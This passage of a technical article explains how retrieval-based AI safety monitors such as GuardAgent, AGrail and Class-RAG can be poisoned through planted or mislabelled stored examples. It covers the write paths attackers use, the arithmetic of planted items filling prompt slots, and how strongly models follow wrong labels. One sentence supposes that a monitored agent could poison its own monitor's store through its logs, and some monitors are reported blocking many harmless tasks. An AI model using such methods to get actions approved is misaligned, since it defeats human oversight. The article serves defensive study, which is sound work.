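# Poisoning a safety monitor through its own stored in-context examples

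## How a safety monitor uses stored examples

A safety monitor is a model that reads a request, an action or a record of an AI agent's work and returns a verdict such as allow or refuse. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send an email or delete a file as well as answer a question. The monitor is usually a separate model running alongside the agent or chatbot it protects. Papers also call it a guard or guardrail.

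Many monitors rely only on their weights, the numbers set during training. Others also use stored examples. Before each verdict, software finds past cases that resemble the new one and pastes them into the monitor's prompt with their labels. Each pasted case is called a demonstration. A language model that classifies a case by reading demonstrations, with no change to its weights, is an in-context classifier. The demonstrations come from an example store, which may hold past cases or rules drawn from them. Choosing which stored items to use is called retrieval.

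A new item in the store can affect the monitor's next verdict. This is convenient for the monitor's operators, but it also creates a way to attack it. Someone who gets a misleading case into the store, or a wrong label onto an existing case, may change later verdicts. Security researchers call this poisoning, and an item made for this purpose is a planted example.

### From event to verdict

Suppose an office agent is about to email a spreadsheet of customer records to an outside accountant. The monitor receives the proposed action before the agent carries it out. An embedding model converts the text of the action into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A search program compares that list with the list for every stored item and fetches the k nearest, where k is often between one and four. Perhaps the nearest items are a payroll file sent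 to the firm's auditor, labelled allow, and a customer list sent to a personal email address, labelled refuse. The software puts both into the prompt with the new action and the instructions, and the monitor returns its verdict. Some systems then store the event as a new item, with a label that may come from a user's complaint, a reviewer or the monitor itself.

Write x for the case, M for the store and s(x, m) for the similarity between the case and a stored item m. The retrieved set and the verdict are then

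$$R_k(x, M) = \text{the } k \text{ items } m \in M \text{ with the largest } s(x, m)$$

$$v = G(x \mid R_k(x, M)) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{refuse}\}$$

where G is the monitor with its weights and instructions held fixed. If the retrieved set is empty, the result is the zero-shot verdict, the one the same monitor gives with no stored examples in its prompt.

Under this formula, a poisoned item has no effect on the verdict for x unless it ranks among the k nearest stored items, however wrong its label is. If it does rank there, it replaces another item in the prompt. Even then, the verdict may stay the same, because it also depends on G's weights, its instructions and the other demonstrations.

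*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a content-moderation system from Meta that follows this pipeline closely. Each entry in its store holds a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation written by a larger language model. The store has a safe half and an unsafe half, and the search retrieves the two nearest entries from each. The classifier's input therefore always includes both labels, and a new entry can displace only an entry with the same label. The final output is one token, and the score is the probability that this token is "unsafe". Meta fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to use such references, so Class-RAG is not a pure in-context classifier. After that training, the store can still be changed without updating the model's weights.

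### What the store holds

The simplest store contains raw cases. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) keeps a collection of known jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. It scores a new request by its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks. A second collection holds summaries of attack strategies from academic papers and technical reports, so that the monitor can recognise a known technique in unfamiliar wording.

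The second collection exists because raw cases generalise poorly. Several systems go further and store only what they derive from cases. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns user reports into general rules, with narrower local rules where the reports conflict. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores paired cells, each stating when to block a kind of request and when to permit a harmless one that looks like it. *VEPA* (2026) builds a formal policy from occasional allow-or-refuse feedback. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, retrieves passages from policy documents instead of cases, so a moderation team changes the classifier by editing the documents.

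Auditing stored rules is different from auditing stored raw cases. Anyone who knows the policy can read a raw case and judge whether its label is right. A rule drawn from thirty reports may look sensible on its own but still rest on three bad ones, so an auditor needs a record of which reports went into it. A mistake in a rule also affects more decisions than a mistake in one example, because the rule applies to many later cases.

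### GuardAgent

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor whose memory holds worked solutions. The operator supplies the safety rules in ordinary language and a description of the agent. For every action, the monitor receives the agent's input and its output log. A language model writes a step-by-step plan for checking the input and log against the rules, then turns the plan into a short program. Running the program produces the verdict and the reasons for it. In one example, a hospital administrator asks a records agent for a patient's lab results. The program compares the databases needed for the answer with those administrators may use, finds that they may not use the lab database, and denies the request.

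Demonstrations enter at both the planning and the coding step. A memory item has four parts,

$$D = [I_D, O_D, P_D, C_D]$$

which are the agent's input, its output log, the plan and the code from an earlier case. None of the four is a plain allow-or-refuse label. What the model learns from an item is how to carry out a check, and a bad item would have to do its damage through a faulty plan or faulty code. Retrieval picks the items with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the current case, meaning the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. That measure compares spelling and has no access to meaning.

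Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on two benchmarks they built. EICU-AC has 316 questions that staff in three roles, each with different access rights, ask a hospital-records agent. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks, half of which break one of six rules, such as not letting a user without a driving licence rent a car. The memory started with hand-written demonstrations, one for EICU-AC and three for Mind2Web-SC. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, GuardAgent was right on 98.7% of the EICU-AC cases and 90.0% of the Mind2Web-SC cases.

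Accuracy combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences. The missed-harm rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Xiang and colleagues report for Mind2Web-SC. Since that benchmark has 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, each count is also a percentage.

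| Monitor | Harmful cases let through, of 100 | Harmless cases blocked, of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with demonstrations, no program | 35 | 0 | 82.5% |
| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 90.0% |
| GuardAgent with Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 8 | 93.0% |

The two GuardAgent versions differ by only three points in accuracy, but one lets through more than three times as much harm, while only the other blocks legitimate work. Which is better depends on the traffic. At an 8% false refusal rate, a service that handles 10,000 harmless requests a day would turn away about 800 of them. Planted examples that favour "allow" can let more harmful actions through, and planted examples that favour "refuse" can make a monitor block so much legitimate work that its owners switch it off.

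It is hard to say how much of GuardAgent's accuracy comes from the memory, because the paper's ablation (a test that removes part of a system to see what gets worse) removed "toolbox and memory" together. The toolbox holds ready-made functions that GuardAgent's programs can call, and the memory holds demonstrations for writing those programs. Without either, accuracy on EICU-AC fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. Most of that drop came from broken code rather than worse judgement. Of 316 programs, 29 failed to run at first, and automatic debugging fixed nine. In a separate test that varied only the number of demonstrations, a very small number was enough for decent accuracy.

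Another test replaced the most similar demonstrations with the least similar. On the hospital benchmark, the monitor got about two more of the 316 cases wrong. On the web benchmark, the reported accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 84.0%, but the lower figure conflicts with others in the same row. A recall of 79% with no false alarms, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, gives an accuracy of 89.5%. The real loss may therefore have been a single case, which would be little evidence for careful retrieval.

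These results are also old for the field. The paper by Xiang and colleagues dates from June 2024, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and uses GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3. The results show that the design can work, but they are a poor guide to how much a current model would benefit, since it may need less help to write a correct check.

### AGrail

GuardAgent's experiments began with examples that people had written. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lets the monitor write and revise its own memory while it works. Each item in that memory is a checklist containing a type of agent action, the safety categories that apply to it and the checks to run before allowing it.

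A small model rewrites the proposed action without specific names, once in words and once as a tool command, so that the monitor can find the right checklist. "Move this invoice to that folder" might become "move a file to a location". The memory stores each checklist under both forms together. A language model, which Luo and colleagues call the Analyzer, retrieves the checklist for the most similar action. It adds missing checks and merges repeated ones, or writes a new list if the old one does not fit. A second copy of the same model, the Executor, deletes checks that seem redundant or wrong and settles the rest by reasoning or by calling a tool. For example, a tool can check whether the destination folder already contains a file with the same name that the move would overwrite. A single "unsafe" result blocks the action.

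The surviving checks then go back into memory. They overwrite the earlier entry if the Analyzer reports that the action is already stored, or if the similarity between the two actions is above 0.8. No person approves the change, and the system has no correct label to compare it with. If the Executor wrongly deletes a check, the review of the next similar action starts from the shorter list, and the only safeguard is that the Analyzer may put the check back.

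Luo and colleagues compared three conditions on Mind2Web-SC: no memory, a memory filled on training cases and then frozen, and a memory that kept changing during the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.6, 96.5 and 99.1 respectively, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9, 70.9 and 84.1. When the test cases came from kinds of website absent from the training cases, Claude scored 89.7, 93.9 and 94.6, and GPT-4o-mini scored 65.9, 68.0 and 77.8. This is cleaner evidence for memory than GuardAgent's ablation, because only the memory changed between conditions. A builder would be reluctant to freeze the store, because in three of the four comparisons most of the gain came only when the memory could keep changing.

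In the same paper, Luo and colleagues shuffled the order in which the cases arrived, using three random seeds. Claude's accuracy hardly changed, at 99.1% ± 1.2, but GPT-4o-mini's averaged 72.8% ± 8.3. The experiment involved no attack, and the cases and labels were the same each time, so the order alone changed many of the weaker model's verdicts.

Both designs did worse in later tests. In 2026, Choi and colleagues tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, after rewording the tasks with six jailbreak methods. GuardAgent refused 52% to 53% of the harmless tasks, and AGrail refused 28% to 32%. Choi and colleagues built a competing system, their experiments centred on the small model Qwen3-8B, and AgentHarm lacks the kind of exact access rules that GuardAgent was made to enforce. Still, the zero false refusals in the table above do not hold in every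 setting.

### Why builders accept a writable store

The alternative to adding an example is retraining, which was slow for most of this period. In 2024, Chen, Shen and colleagues put retraining at several days to weeks and a change to Class-RAG's store at minutes to hours. In their tests on a mixture of unsafe prompts and harmless picture captions that the classifier had not trained on, it scored 0.229 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With no further training, the score rose to 0.791 when the classifier used a store of 1,691 examples that included prompts from the new source. Some of those examples came from the validation half of the same dataset, so the gain comes from having seen examples similar to the test cases. Teams are often in this position right after discovering an attack, when they have a few captured prompts and expect more like them.

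A few examples may be enough to weaken a new jailbreak. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added examples to the prompt of the protected chatbot itself, without a separate monitor. Each example pairs a harmful request, disguised by the attack in question, with a refusal. In a preliminary experiment from May 2025, with Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models of seven or eight billion parameters, four suitable examples brought the average missed-harm rate, here the share of harmful requests the chatbot complied with, below 10%.

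The monitor first has to retrieve the right four examples from its store. Chen, Wei and colleagues mixed examples of a new attack into stores of 500 to 50,000 other items and checked whether the top four results belonged to that attack. For two of the three attacks, 8 to 16 stored examples were enough for nearly perfect retrieval, even from the largest store. Examples of the third attack, which translates the request into another language, were harder to retrieve, partly because the store already contained multilingual prompts.

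The main test used more stored examples, 100 per attack, and had more mixed results. The average missed-harm rate fell from 13.3% to 0.0% for the translation attack and from 58.3% to 9.7% for Renellm, which wraps a request inside another task. For Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024, the rate fell from 53.4% to 20.4%, and a third of the attacks still worked on the Qwen model. A few examples helped a lot against every attack tried, but it is too strong to say that four examples stop a new attack. The models tested were also small and are now well behind the frontier.

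The retrieval result is also a reason to worry about poisoning. If a monitor can reliably retrieve a dozen honest items from a store of 50,000, the size of the store offers little protection by itself against poisoned items. Protection depends on how many stored items are similar to the case being judged, and an unusual case may have very few.

Speed has also become a weaker reason to use an example store since 2024. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at the security company Sangfor that has no such store. Software agents generate training data for each new threat, check it and retrain a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier. A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Ming and colleagues also say that a memory of past attacks cannot help against an attack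 nobody has met yet and copes poorly with variants. They have an interest in that comparison because the alternative is their own system, which also needs a person to confirm each new threat. Still, builders can now choose between a store they can update in minutes and a training pipeline that takes most of a day. Retraining still carries a risk from bad data, but it leaves some hours for somebody to inspect the batch.

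Many builders will still want the store because rules differ between organisations and users send corrections a few at a time. Kim and colleagues argue that repeated fine-tuning on such sparse feedback is often impractical. Each customer can also have different stored examples while all customers share the same model.

The monitor uses retrieved examples as evidence of what is acceptable, and it has no independent way to tell a sound precedent from a planted one. Yet the examples often begin as the monitored agent's actions or its users' text, and their labels may come from those users or from the monitor's own earlier verdicts. In AGrail, even the key used to store a checklist is a paraphrase of the agent's action. Choi and colleagues write that a writable memory "is itself an attack surface". An operator could close it by freezing the store, but would lose the quick updates that were the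 reason for having one.

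## Who can write to the example store

An operator who leaves the example store open needs to know who can change it, which usually includes more people than those with a database password. The write path is every step by which an event becomes an item in the store. A customer without database access can supply the text of a stored case by sending a request, and may set its label by filing a complaint.

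### Drawing the write path

Tracing a stored item back to its sources shows who could have influenced it. Suppose the monitor refused to let the office agent email customer records to the outside accountant. The user complained that the accountant was authorised, and the software stored the case with the label "allow". The item's text came from the agent's proposed action, which drew on the user's request and perhaps on an email from the accountant. The label came from the complaint. If a model later condensed this case and four similar ones into a rule, everyone who contributed to the text of those five cases had some influence on the rule's wording.

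| Step | What settles the result | Who may influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the case | The logged request, action or record | The user, the agent, and anyone whose email, file or web page the agent read |
| Label | A reviewer, a complaint, another model or the monitor's own verdict | Anyone who can complain, and the author of whatever the reviewer or model read |
| Decision to store | A fixed rule or a model's judgement | Anyone who can cause the event that triggers storage |
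| Rule or summary | The model that condenses the cases | The authors of those cases, and anyone who affects which cases the model reads and in what order |
| Retrieval rank | Similarity between the stored text and the new case | The authors of both texts |

It helps to note the least trusted party that can influence each step. Human review of labels is less independent than it seems if the reviewer reads only the agent's own account of what it did. Untrusted parties can also influence retrieval rank, which is easy to overlook because no one sets it by hand. A person who wants a harmful request approved usually writes that request, and so controls one of the two texts that the search program compares.

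*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classifies writes to an agent's memory by what triggers them and what determines their content, and describes four channels. An agent may store something because a text told it to, because a standing policy tells it to keep useful information, because its context is full and it has to summarise, or because it has finished a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure. The outside text dictates the stored words only in the first channel. A model chooses them in the other three, so an operator who blocks every "remember this" instruction closes only one of the four channels. AGrail rewrites its checklists after each action, which resembles the fourth channel.

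### Direct access, feedback and logs

Some attackers can insert items directly, for example because they have taken over an administrator's account or because the store draws on a source that outsiders can edit. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed this kind of access in *AgentPoison*. Their attacker could add a few items, knew the inner workings of the embedding model, and needed a particular phrase to appear in the later request. They tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted items 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, while performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better than the figure for the whole attack.

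An attacker may also need only a user account. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker just sends requests and reads the answers. All users share one memory, and a user's feedback after each request helps decide whether the agent stores the record, so the attacker influences both the record's text and its approval. The attack, called MINJA, got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended faulty reasoning 76.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues tested agents for web shopping, health records and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attack on the health-records agent aimed to make it answer a question about one patient with another patient's data.

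AgentPoison and MINJA both test attacks on task agents, not monitors. An attack succeeded if the agent took a wrong action or gave a wrong answer, and neither study measured whether a monitor let more harm through. A monitor with an example store uses much the same storage and retrieval as these agents, so the findings about attacker access apply to monitors better than the attack success rates do.

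People with no account can reach the example store through the agent's own log. Dash and colleagues assumed an outsider who could only place text where the agent would read it, and could not access the agent's memory directly or send messages as a user. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. Stored instructions affected a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES.

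One of Dash and colleagues' attacks resembles poisoning an example store. It plants a fabricated record of a past success, formatted like the agent's own experience. OpenClaw stored such records 31.67% of the time and HERMES 73.33%, and the stored records changed later behaviour in 11.72% and 35.45% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 4% for OpenClaw and 26% for HERMES. Part of the gap comes from how the agents read their memories. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session. A monitor that retrieves examples before every verdict is more like HERMES. These rates may not hold in deployment, because in many test cases the researchers pasted the planted text into the prompt as labelled external data instead of letting the agent come across it.

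*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of attack, gives the attacker even less access. The attacker changes only the result of a tool call, not the user's requests, the system prompt or the memory software. The altered result enters the session log, the memory system writes memories from that log, and later sessions retrieve them. If a monitor's store holds agent logs, text from a stranger's web page can reach the monitor's prompt in the same way.

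In all of these studies, the attacker was a person outside the agent. An agent that had learned to get its actions approved could also reach the example store through its log, and would have better access than an outsider because it writes much of that log itself.

Security practitioners already treat memory poisoning as a class of vulnerability. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as the work of more than 100 experts. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes the core problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward and continues to trust it. The article's main example is a flaw that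 Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a user approved installing a project's dependencies, malicious text could reach the agent's persistent memory and affect later sessions in other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which reduced the authority of the stored text rather than controlling who can write it.

### Labels the monitor gave itself

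Some monitors store their own verdicts as labels. Suppose such a monitor wrongly allows an agent to send a customer list to a personal email address. The software stores the case as "allow". When a similar request arrives, the software retrieves that case, the monitor allows the new request too, and the store now holds two wrong examples. An attacker has to cause only the first mistake, and an accidental one starts the same loop.

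A small model shows when the loop is dangerous. Let each new case retrieve one case from the previous generation, and let each verdict become the label for the next. The monitor errs with probability b when the retrieved label is right and with probability c when it is wrong. If e is the share of wrong labels in generation t, then

$$e_{t+1} = b(1-e_t) + c\,e_t, \qquad e^{*} = \frac{b}{1-c+b}$$

where e* is the level at which the share settles, provided c is below 1. Take b as 2%. If the monitor copies a wrong label half the time, errors settle at 3.8%. If it copies nine times in ten, they settle at 16.7%, and if it always copies, they climb towards 100%. A batch of planted labels also fades at different speeds. The excess error shrinks by a factor of c − b per generation, so it halves in about one generation when c is 50% and in between five and six when c is 90%. Real stores keep old items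 and retrieve several at a time, but c, which depends on how closely the monitor follows the labels it is shown, would matter there too.

The best evidence that agents repeat errors in the records they retrieve comes from Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran three agents through long series of tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and varied what each agent added to its memory. The figures are the percentage of tasks done correctly.

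| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

On the first two tasks, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance was better from the start, and for the agent that stored everything, the gap widened as the run went on. Only the stored outputs had changed, so the errors in them caused the difference in performance.

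The network-intrusion agent is the most like a monitor of the three, because it reads features of network traffic and names the type of attack. The loop had little effect on this agent. Storing every result made it get about three more of its 1,200 test cases wrong. But when a language model also judged which records had been useful and deleted the rest, accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. The same deletion method raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when the judgements were based on the correct answers. Letting a language model choose which records to delete can therefore degrade a store even where copying the records does little harm.

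*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, the actions go into the log, and a model reading the log derives the same rule again. Deleting the original rule may not stop this cycle, because the logs it influenced remain. Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept such model-written guidance with agents that used it once and discarded it. The agents that discarded it had higher success rates in all four settings, from 54.7% against 26.7% where the gap was largest to 96.0% against 92.7% where it was smallest.

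That comparison shows that keeping the guidance was harmful, but not that errors passed from one rule to the next. The evidence for this inheritance is thinner. In most of six settings, rules with a poorly performing ancestor were more likely to perform poorly, but Wang and colleagues lacked the group sizes and treat this only as an association. In a separate test of 30 tasks, an agent given deliberately wrong rules succeeded on 20% of the tasks and an agent given no rules succeeded on 23%, a difference of about one task. The cycle is plausible enough to justify an operator recording which items were in the prompt when the monitor reached each verdict, since nobody can trace a rule's descendants without that record.

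### Letting harm through and forcing refusals

Attackers using any of these routes may try to make the monitor either miss harm or refuse harmless requests. A competitor, for instance, might want it to block legitimate work.

To force refusals, an attacker can submit ordinary requests and report them as harmful. A filter that looks for dangerous content will miss these examples because the text is harmless and only the label is wrong. To get a harmful request approved, the attacker needs a similar stored example labelled "allow", which a successful appeal against an earlier refusal can supply. An operator who accepts both complaints and appeals therefore exposes the store to both attacks.

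The store's design can limit what a planted example can do. GuardrailAgent compares each request with its three closest matches in a collection of known jailbreaks. Adding an item can only bring those matches closer or leave them unchanged, so a planted jailbreak can cause refusals but cannot make a harmful request look safer. Class-RAG reserves places for each label, so planted "safe" entries cannot push out the unsafe ones.

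### False records and true records out of context

A planted item does not have to be false. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the process that turns an agent's experiences into lasting memory, and classifies attacks by the part of that process the attacker changes. In content poisoning, the attacker writes the memory directly. In evidence poisoning, the attacker fabricates some of the records, and the model draws the wrong lesson from them. In scope poisoning, the records are authentic, but the attacker changes the contexts they come from, so the model applies the resulting lesson to situations where it does not hold.

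For the office monitor, content poisoning would mean planting a rule that exports to accountants are fine. Evidence poisoning would mean inventing approvals from which a model derives that rule. In scope poisoning, the approvals would be real, but all would date from the annual audit, when the accountants had permission, and the rule would not mention the audit. Pan and colleagues also test two subtler methods, changing which authentic records the memory keeps and changing the order in which the model processes them.

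They tested six models and counted only questions that a model answered properly both with no memory and with clean memory. The success rate is the share of these good decisions that the poisoning overturned. Averaged over the five kinds of attack, this rate ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on multiple-choice questions, and from 49.0% to 87.1% when the models answered in their own words. The best of five defences lowered the average for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by only 8.2 percentage points.

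Claude Sonnet 5 resisted false material fairly well on the multiple-choice questions. Poisoned content overturned 20.4% of its good decisions and poisoned evidence 19.1%. Scope poisoning, which uses authentic records in the wrong context, overturned 46.9%, so resistance to fabricated material does not guarantee resistance to scope poisoning. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, scope poisoning was the least effective of the three, overturning 71.3% of good decisions, compared with 90.6% for content and 78.5% for evidence.

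Scope poisoning is also hard to find by spot checks. With a scope-poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still answered correctly on 99.4% of questions inside the context that the records came from, but on only 26.7% of questions outside it. An auditor who tested a rule on the cases it was drawn from would see almost nothing wrong. Checking each record's label would not help either, because every label is correct.

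MemForm uses synthetic scenarios, each contrasting two prepared behaviours. The victims are again task agents rather than monitors, and the scores do not separate approving harm from refusing harmless work. The results can help decide which parts of a write path need watching, but they cannot predict how often a monitor would miss harm.

### How many planted examples reach the prompt

Once planted items are in the store, their effect depends on how many of them the search program retrieves together. Take a monitor that puts eight examples in each prompt, and suppose at first that it draws them at random from a large store with a poison rate of 5% of all items. The chances of at least one planted example, and of a majority of five or more, are

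$$P(\text{at least }1) = 1 - 0.95^{8} \approx 0.34$$

$$P(\text{at least }5) = \sum_{j=5}^{8} \binom{8}{j}\, 0.05^{j}\, 0.95^{8-j} \approx 0.000015$$

With a 5% poison rate and random selection, about a third of prompts contain a planted example, but only about 1.5 in 100,000 contain five or more. If it takes several bad examples to change the monitor's verdict, this poison rate may have little effect.

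Similarity retrieval changes the arithmetic. Let an attacker plant eight items, all about one narrow topic, in a store of 10,000. The poison rate is 0.08% of the store, and under random selection only about 0.6% of prompts would contain even one of them. But a request on that topic retrieves the nearest items. Write m for the number of planted items, k for the number of places in the prompt, and G for the number of genuine items that are closer to the request than the farthest planted one. Ignoring ties, the number of planted items in the prompt is at least

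$$\min\bigl(m,\ \max(0,\ k-G)\bigr)$$

If the attacker plants eight items (m = 8) and the monitor retrieves eight examples (k = 8), the planted items fill every example slot in the prompt when no genuine items are closer to the query. If five genuine items are closer, at least three slots remain for planted ones, and if eight are closer, the formula doesn't guarantee the attacker any slots. The formula doesn't include the size of the store, so the number of planted items near the query matters more than their share of the store. Many monitors retrieve fewer than eight examples, so an attacker needs fewer planted items to fill the slots. When k is one, a single planted item can be the only precedent the monitor reads.

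This kind of damage is hard to see in a monitor's overall accuracy. If the narrow topic accounts for one request in a thousand, getting all of those requests wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, and their results fit the calculation. They attacked a health-records agent that retrieved up to three memories per question. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question, success dropped to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

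The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate at which planted records got through also fell, from 100% to 26.67%. On Llama, that rate stayed near 100%, but the model no longer acted on the planted records, perhaps because it followed the correct examples instead. The test used only one pair of patients, and the six extra records also lowered the planted share of a tiny store, so the test alone cannot show that the nearby records caused the resistance. It does show that success rates measured on an empty memory can badly overstate the danger to a well-stocked one.

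An operator can estimate G before any attack by taking typical requests of each kind and counting the genuine items near them in the store. Common requests may have hundreds, while a rare but serious action, such as a first payment to a new supplier, may have two or three.

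## How far a classifier follows the labels in its prompt

A planted example that reaches the prompt may still not change the monitor's verdict. The loop model above uses assumed values for c, the probability that the monitor errs when the retrieved label is wrong. Researchers have measured something close to c in ordinary text classification by giving a language model examples with wrong labels and counting how many answers change. Their results range from almost no effect to a change in most answers.

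### The prior and the mapping

A trained model tends to answer one way or the other before it reads any examples. This tendency is its prior, and the zero-shot verdict shows which answer it favours. The examples in the prompt add a mapping from texts to labels. When the labels are right, the prior and the mapping usually favour the same answer, so high accuracy does not show which one the model used. Researchers separate the two by changing the labels and keeping the texts the same.

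A simple formula shows how the two might combine:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{allow})} = a(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, y_i$$

Here a(x) is the prior for the case x, y is +1 for an example labelled "refuse" and −1 for one labelled "allow", and w is the example's weight. Suppose a prompt holds four "allow" examples with a weight of 0.8 each, which together subtract 3.2 from a(x). For a request for help poisoning a relative, a(x) might be 4, which gives a 98% chance of refusal with no examples. The four examples cut that to 69%, so refusal is still more likely. Training cannot settle whether the office agent may email a particular accountant, so a(x) is near zero for that case, and the same examples cut the chance of refusal from 50% to 4%.

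The numbers are invented and real models are less tidy, but some research supports treating examples as evidence that accumulates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a mathematical model to the way examples change a language model's answers. In a test with flipped labels on financial news, the mathematical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behavior. The language model also needed far more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as expected if it had a firm prior about good and bad news.

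### Two early results that seemed to conflict

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an influential early paper, suggested that labels hardly matter. It tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Other changes did more harm. In most set-ups, taking the examples' text from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. With the standard way of prompting, using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points. The models seemed to learn from the examples what the inputs looked like and which answers were available, and then to classify using what they already knew.

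A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reported a very different result in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They flipped labels instead of randomising them, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They used six datasets with two labels each, including one on hate speech, and put 32 examples in each prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 90.3% of the time with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. Guessing would score 50%, so the model usually followed the flipped labels.

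Small models in the same study barely reacted, and GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also seemed to help. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions did no worse than guessing. Instruction tuning is no guarantee, however, because text-davinci-002 is one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models.

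The conflict arises partly because random and flipped labels are different tests. With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the right and wrong examples roughly cancel in the formula and the prior determines the answer. Flipped labels all shift the result toward the wrong answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of their four comparisons with smaller models, wrong labels still kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

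Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test and suggested four further reasons for the small effect. The earlier study measured final answers rather than probabilities, mostly used 16 examples, included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and used some tasks on which the models may have been close to guessing. In their tests, LLaMA-2-70B assigned less probability to the correct label on all nine tasks when the example labels were random. On hate speech, its average log likelihood fell by 0.34, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct label fell by about 29%.

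A change in a monitor's probability scores matters even if most of its answers stay the same. If an operator blocks everything above a fixed score, as Class-RAG's design allows, bad examples can push a borderline case across that threshold while a test of typical cases shows little damage.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models can learn a mapping they have never seen. They gave models private messages between two of the researchers and asked which of the two had written each one. The models could not have learned those writing styles in training, yet nearly all of them did better than chance after reading labelled examples. With flipped labels on familiar tasks, the models followed the reversed mapping better than chance but stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the gap levelled off as the number of examples grew. An instruction announcing the flip helped at first and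 then stopped helping. So there may be a limit to how far more examples can push a model, which the simple sum in the formula does not include.

Even very small models respond to the labels in their prompts. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of about one billion parameters and varied the share of correct labels. On tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, performance depended heavily on that share, which they note contradicts the 2022 result. Adding more examples made performance worse when only a quarter or none of the labels were correct, but helped most of the models when three quarters were correct. A few errors among many good examples may therefore do little, but a longer prompt does not protect a classifier if most of its examples are mislabeled.

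### Partial flips in small models

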